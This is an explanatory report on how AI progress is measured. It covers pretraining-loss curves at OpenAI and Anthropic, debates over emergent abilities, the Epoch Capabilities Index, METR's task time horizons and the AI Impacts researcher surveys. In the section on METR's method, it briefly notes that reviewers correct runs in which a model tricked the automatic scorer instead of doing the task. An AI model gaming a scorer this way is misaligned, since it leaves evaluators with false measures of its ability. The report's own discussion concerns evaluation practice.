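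Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of this suddenness is real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over a wide range of sizes, then did much better at 13 billion parameters.

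Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent leaps in ability came from how the tests were scored. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic answers with some digits right, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

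This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter because for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, and an attacker who gets nine steps of ten right may still fail. There is also some evidence of thresholds that do not depend on scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value, even under scores that gave partial credit.

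### Predicting test scores from loss

In practice, the dispute is about whether anyone can predict the effects of a lower loss. Three studies from 2025 had mixed results.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues) predicted the accuracy of larger models in two steps. It used small models, trained with about 1% of the larger models' compute, to extrapolate the loss on each task, then converted that loss into accuracy. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, but missed by more on tests with noisier scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues) got better results by predicting accuracy directly from training compute, since errors in a two-step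 method can compound.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho) was much less encouraging. It reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of tasks. Small changes in the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely. The three findings are compatible, because a researcher can predict scores well on tests chosen for their regular trends and still fail on most others. All three studies used base models far smaller than those at the frontier, and mostly short tests, so they provide little evidence about predicting whether a model can carry out a week of engineering.

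Reinforcement learning adds another complication for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Letting a model reason at length before answering does not lower its perplexity, according to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's argument, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

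OpenAI still expects loss to indicate future capabilities. It associates a log-perplexity of about 0.76 with its first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI made the link to mathematics after the fact, and it does not specify which further capabilities it expects. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

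### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI's series covers 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. The company measured the log-perplexity of each base model on the same held-out data from its own codebase. Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants companies to use loss when setting common limits on training. The values below come from overfeed.news for the two oldest models and from 机器之心 for the others, and the perplexities are calculated from them.

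| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.1 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 |

Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI did not immediately follow with similar ones. Mowshowitz says the new decline began with GPT-5.3 and notes that GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5. Most of the fall therefore came after GPT-5.5.

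Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model, and estimated from the data where the lines meet. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than six years.

Loss clearly fell faster in the later period, but how many times faster is uncertain. The second line covers only about nine months, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A high ratio also partly reflects how slowly loss fell in the earlier period. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.041 a year, nearly twice the earlier rate and about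 a quarter of the later one.

### Anthropic's curve, and why only the shapes compare

Anthropic's series begins with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.295 in early 2024, and three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 reached 0.237. Three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Kaplan published the series in reply to Pachocki, along with his reservations about using loss as a limit.

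Anthropic's loss of 0.225 can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.732, because the two companies used different data and some text is more predictable. Repetitive code, for example, gives a lower loss than poetry for any model. O'Shei (2026) notes in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

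Percentage reductions in loss can't be compared between companies either, because progress on a given text depends on how much of the loss a model could still remove. Loss fell by 19% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's November model, and by 19% between o3 and OpenAI's November model. If the irreducible loss were 0.5 on OpenAI's data and 0.1 on Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 42% of the removable loss and Anthropic 30%. With other values of irreducible loss, the order could reverse. To compare loss levels, both companies would have to test their base models on the same text and report loss per byte, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

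One can compare when each curve flattens and steepens. Both were flat for much of 2024 and steepened in 2026. According to Techkoll, METR found the change less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's had kept falling. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the November 2026 model. The later decline was roughly 2.4 times as fast, but this comparison overstates the speedup because the November model appears on the chart before its release and the others do not.

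### Rival explanations for the 2026 break

Better training methods could explain the break. Kaplan argues that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss now reflects its abilities far better than its total training compute does. Anthropic's own figures support him, since its loss fell through 2026 even though most of the models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The case is weaker for OpenAI, because outsiders don't know how much compute each model took and so can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

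AI systems may have helped to find those methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not cancelled the gain. He also thinks part of the recent speed-up happened because progress became easier, as it did with reinforcement learning, and not because of more effort. The timing counts against AI assistance as the main cause at OpenAI, because models released around February 2026 relied on methods that researchers had developed months earlier with help from weaker AI systems. AI assistance more plausibly explains why the fall continued through the autumn than why it started.

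A third possibility is that OpenAI released a backlog of improvements all at once. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and reports that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as the combined result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used compute it already had for one or more larger runs. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 at five to six months, long enough for a training run of three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but treats it as the default and criticises METR for leaving it out.

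The backlog account fits OpenAI's long plateau and the date of the bend better than the alternatives. It explains Anthropic less well, because Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster even though the company was not obviously recovering from the same failure. It seems likely that progress accelerated at both companies and that OpenAI also had a larger, one-off catch-up.

Some of the break may be a measurement artefact. The tokenizer that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o has a larger vocabulary than its predecessor. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 on the old scale. Loss would then have improved during the apparent plateau, and the contrast with 2026 would be smaller. But this change could not have caused the 2026 fall. A tokenizer could have caused that fall by itself only if OpenAI had switched again,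 to one that splits the same code into about 19% more tokens.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but doubtful. Random noise is an unlikely cause, because every model was tested on the same text and several successive models improved. A change in training data is a more serious concern. Raschka notes that developers adjust the share of code in the training mix, among other things, and a model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's codebase better without improving as much on other text.

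Composite capability scores are a further reason for caution, since they show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll reports on a METR research note of 5 December that offers a possible explanation. Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, and that the mix of this skill and base-model quality behind OpenAI models' scores has changed over time. If longer reasoning drove the gains in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining took over in 2026, the scores could rise steadily while the loss curve bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

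### What data would separate them

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the fall. If they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or better data.

That chart would not show when OpenAI found them. To learn that, outsiders would need the company's record of the small test runs in which researchers try out ideas before using them in a full-size model. If there was a backlog, the small runs would show steady gains throughout 2024 and 2025, and only the released models would show a jump. If research itself had sped up, the gains in small runs would cluster in late 2025 and 2026.

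AI's contribution is harder to establish because doing so requires evidence about who proposed, ran and interpreted the experiments, and how long the work would have taken without AI. Even access to internal evidence may not be enough. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted from its assessment had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

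Checking whether the bend is an artefact would be much easier. OpenAI could test the same 13 models on a larger and more varied set of texts, including prose and other companies' code, and publish the loss per byte with a margin of error. If the bend appeared only on OpenAI's code, it would be weak evidence about general ability.

Later models will also help to distinguish between the explanations. If OpenAI's released models keep improving at METR's faster rate, one will reach a log-perplexity of 0.70 around April 2027. At the average rate since GPT-4, which is closer to the rate expected after a backlog has cleared, that would not happen until mid-2028.

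## Composite benchmark scores and task time horizons

Pretraining loss describes a base model before reinforcement learning and without tools or extra computation for reasoning. Comparing finished models requires test results, which are patchy because developers report different tests and the best models soon score near the maximum on most of them. The two main ways to build a continuous record from these results are to estimate time horizons or to calculate a composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on a common scale even when they share few tests.

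### How an index joins tests that few models share

ECI uses item-response theory, a branch of statistics that can compare students who sat different exam papers. Each model has an ability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. A logistic curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the known scores.

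Suppose there are two tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and three models.

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | No result |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | No result | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives θ − b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope. Model A's 73% puts it 10 points above the difficulty of the easy test. B is 20 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one. C is level with the hard test and therefore 20 points ahead of A, although A and C have no test in common. The scores determine only these distances, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If A were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and C were GPT-5, B would be at 140.

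The formula also shows why saturated tests add little information. A model 10 points better than C would score 73% on the hard test, where C scores 50%. On the easy test it would score 98% against C's 95%, and a few faulty questions could mask a difference that small.

Errors can spread through the links between tests. Suppose B had seen some of the easy test's questions during training and would otherwise have scored 82%. The true difficulty gap between the two tests would then be only 25 points, so C's calculated lead over A would be five points too large, even though C never took the contaminated test. The lead also depends on the slopes, and would shrink to 15 points if the hard test had a slope of 0.2. With many models and benchmarks, such errors partly cancel out, unless most of the models share the same fault.

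A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. A model that excels at mathematics but reads charts badly can get the same score as one that performs evenly across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to any external unit of measurement, but that the lack of such a unit makes the index harder to interpret.

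### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from the coding benchmark WeirdML. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

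A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best fit the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply steady progress after 2024, whereas a hyperbola implies progress keeps speeding up.

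WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and recent RL training has not focused on that kind of task. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so they are good evidence of a speed-up in those areas but weaker evidence of one elsewhere.

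### Anthropic's scores since October 2025

In November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The main evidence it could make public was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which also covers unreleased models. AECI has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The earlier period began in March 2024, and METR's range for the speed-up in overall capabilities is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which goes slightly beyond the measurement because a point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research.

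The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't test. It was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to see how much the result depended on the choice of lines. A jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the points quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for researchers to make use of the model, it is 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay suspects that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. Two of the internal points share their dates with released models and are probably other versions of them, so the chart contains less independent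 evidence than the number of points suggests. The error bars are also wide.

METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

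Capability grows through both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the increase at two to three times. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments doesn't rise, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so her rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and Cotra's figure applies only if AI caused the doubling.

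In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separates ECI by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's rather than the whole industry's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and the whole frontier seemed to accelerate because OpenAI held the lead. Anthropic's slope did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, and this change is visible in ordinary ECI without any internal models. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar amount. If the industry had sped up twice, it would now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, which it is not. On this reading, METR measured the gain from large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

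This explains the timing and size of the change well, but it doesn't as easily explain why Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026. As Kaplan notes, that loss does not depend on the RL stage, so a late gain from RL cannot have lowered it. dprkay quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. RL probably produced much of the initial rise, and better base models probably contributed more as 2026 went on. AI may have helped researchers find those later improvements, but we can't tell how much from the public AECI scores.

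### How METR calculates a time horizon

AECI has recently risen by roughly 29 points a year, a number that means little to most people. METR's time horizon expresses a similar kind of progress in hours. It uses a logistic curve much like ECI's, but measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs to do it.

METR first pays people to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they average about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as quickly as they can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that they may use the web but, on most tasks, not AI assistants. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three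 people succeed in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in early 2026, it lacked valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

METR then connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. Staff adjust this setup on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each test task. Reviewers look for runs where the model tricked the automatic scorer instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

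Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the left-hand side by β.

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. For an 80% chance of success, the left side of the equation must equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 8 hours, which is 8 / 2^2.31, or about 1.6 hours. On the same curve, the model has an 86% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 32-hour task.

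A 99% horizon for this model would be only about two and a half minutes, so anyone who needs near-perfect reliability learns little from a 50% horizon of 8 hours. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

The slope determines the ratio between the published 50% and 80% horizons. With a slope of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If every model had the same slope, the two horizons would always grow at the same rate.

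### What a horizon of eight hours means

The time horizon refers to how long the work would take a person. An AI agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it can do, partly because it often writes a program in one go.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% time horizon, even though they take people the same amount of time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the groups of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Running a model again after it fails therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

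The people METR times are also new to each project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner. Real jobs also involve vague goals and other people, whereas METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rates each task on 16 "messiness" factors, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than eight. In METR's experiments, models did worse on messier tasks, and they did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole.

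### Latest values and doubling times

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR was more confident in a wider range of one to four doublings a year.

The table shows how the horizon has grown. The GPT-4 value comes from Nguyen and Fithian, the GPT-5 value from METR, and the two Claude values from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra value comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's account of METR's November 2026 update.

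| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR expanded its tasks in early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. METR's own estimates were about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for those released in 2025 alone. Faisal gives the doubling time in METR's November update as about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training compute, but the November figure shows no slowdown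 yet.

The 80% horizon may show less dramatic progress. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar, but commenters on the essay pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2, while its 50% horizon had jumped. The two horizons can diverge when the fitted slope changes. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 1.1 hours if it is 0.4. A few lucky successes on long tasks would flatten the curve. One commenter reported that some METR staff thought measurement noise had raised the recent 50% estimates.

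### Checks on the method

The method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Over most of the range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes.

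Within that range, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is not much harder for an AI than one that takes three minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 scores they used, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Their method moved some of those models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The two methods gave similar horizons for the strongest models, so the flat stretch in difficulty makes the progress of the GPT-4 years less meaningful but barely affects recent values.

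Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability on its tasks better than it measures the length of task a model can finish. The exponential trend holds either way, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it.

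Human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data without treating those timings as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the normal difference between two people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

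The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. At the current rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without more data from METR. If METR did, the human times for the long tasks are too short compared with those for the easier ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

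METR's first and second sets of tasks are not independent tests of the trend. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that they share 155 tasks, out of 170 in the first set and 228 in the second. Agreement between them therefore can't rule out a fault in the shared tasks.

The method may also fail outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which the time humans took on a task poorly predicted AI success, both in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For example, the questions about an hour-long video may all be easy, in which case the video's length is a poor measure of difficulty.

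### Why the tests are running out of range

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including long ones that the model often fails. By spring 2026 it had too few of the long ones. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, for example, as 5.3 to 66 hours. In the same post, she writes that only 19 tasks in the set would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

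By a rough calculation, 19 tasks can determine the time horizon only to within a factor of about three. Repeated runs on one task usually end the same way, so each task provides about one independent observation. A success rate of 50% on 19 tasks therefore has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to about 1.6 doublings of task length in each direction. Human times are also more often estimated for the long tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

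*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* argues that the intervals are so wide that the test fails to separate models that obviously differ in ability. That is a fair objection to ranking two models released a few months apart, but it matters less for the trend over several years, in which horizons grew from minutes to days.

The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 extend the range, but timing several experts on a week-long task is expensive, and many of them will fail or give up. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the range of their data, which ended at about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again among week-long tasks, and then a doubling of the horizon would mean much less than it seems to.

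In the same update, Kinniment and colleagues model a capability index, the MCI, separately from the time horizon. In general, an index of ability doesn't need human timings, because researchers can infer a task's difficulty from which models succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting ability directly whenever there is reason to doubt that human time measures difficulty well. The drawback, as with ECI, is that a reader who has never heard of METR can understand "a working week" but not an index score. An index also can't distinguish between the best models if they solve every task in the set.

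### When loss and scores disagree

Loss and capability scores often rank the same models differently. Lorica gives GPT-4o and o3 scores that are 22 points apart, although their losses were almost equal. If those scores are on ECI's scale, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. o3 was also better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming, even though GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss, because OpenAI had used RL to teach o3 to reason at length before answering.

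These cases all come from a period when OpenAI's scores rose quickly and its loss hardly moved. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that its loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, but its composite scores did not speed up to match. Anthropic's figures conflict less, since its loss and its AECI scores both began to improve faster, though not at exactly the same time.

METR's hypothesis of 5 December, that the mix of base-model quality and skill at using a long output has changed over time, could explain the pattern at OpenAI. Such a change could keep an index rising steadily despite a sharp break in the loss trend. As a hypothetical example, suppose that scores rose 20 points a year throughout, and that better base models contributed 2 of those points before 2026 and 14 afterwards. The base models' contribution would have grown sevenfold, as the rate of improvement in loss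 did, while the yearly total stayed the same.

It also requires a coincidence, because gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow just as gains from pretraining sped up. There is some reason to expect this, since RL can no longer grow much faster than total training compute. Companies also have an incentive to put more effort into another method when they get less from one.

As dprkay points out, researchers write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers may train models with those benchmarks in mind. Both practices could make composite scores rise in a straighter line than the underlying ability, hiding a real acceleration.

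Testing the models both when they answer immediately and when they reason first would help show whether METR's hypothesis is right. If it is, the immediate answers of OpenAI's models should have improved slowly in 2024 and 2025 and much faster in 2026, while the extra benefit from reasoning at length should have grown mainly in 2024 and 2025.

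## Expert surveys and market prices

Surveys and market prices summarise what people expect future models to do, unlike composite scores and time horizons, which summarise existing models' test results. Surveys and markets can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as when machines could do every job, and they give the answer as a date or a probability, which is the form most people want.

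### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The largest survey took place in October 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers listed everyone who had published the year before in six leading AI venues, found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to 20,066 people. About 1,600 emails bounced. Of the remaining recipients, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Each participant could claim $50.

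*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI and defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asks respondents to consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better.

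With a response rate of only 15%, the survey's results could be heavily biased. When Grace summarised them in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might have ignored the invitation. Researchers who think human-level AI is too remote to discuss might also have ignored it. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

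At least one known imbalance in who responded makes the forecast dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average recipient, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than other respondents. Other biases may exist, but they would have to be very large to matter as much as the wording of the questions.

### From three answers to one curve

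Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half get the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half get three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each.

AI Impacts then fits a two-parameter gamma distribution to each person's three points, producing a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%. For each future year, it averages the heights of all the curves. The published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

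Suppose three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2045 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 40%, but the median is 20%. If they put the chance by 2080 at 10%, 90% and 100%, the mean is 67% and the median is 90%. The mean is therefore higher than the median in the early years and lower later.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern in the real data. He also checked how well the gamma curves fit people's answers. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points, and more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years away, and the fitted curve gave 99.98% by that date. But the combined result hardly changed when he used curves that matched every answer exactly.

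The method of combining the curves matters far more. With the mean, the forecast for automating all occupations reaches 20% in 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents gave full automation almost no chance even in the distant future. Averaging the years instead would be worse. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

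Adamczewski's preferred analysis, which uses the median and pools the questions about tasks and occupations, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The date most people quote from the same survey is 2047. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, so readers can't simply replace 2047 with 2073.

### How wording moves the date

The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

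The two events should be almost the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap can't come from asking different kinds of researcher. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations, and the gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

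Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may bring to mind obstacles that people overlook when asked about "every task". Some respondents may also have estimated when society would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to. And only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

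Asking for a date or for a probability also makes a large difference, as the median raw answers in Adamczewski's analysis show.

| What respondents had to estimate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the chance is 50% | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

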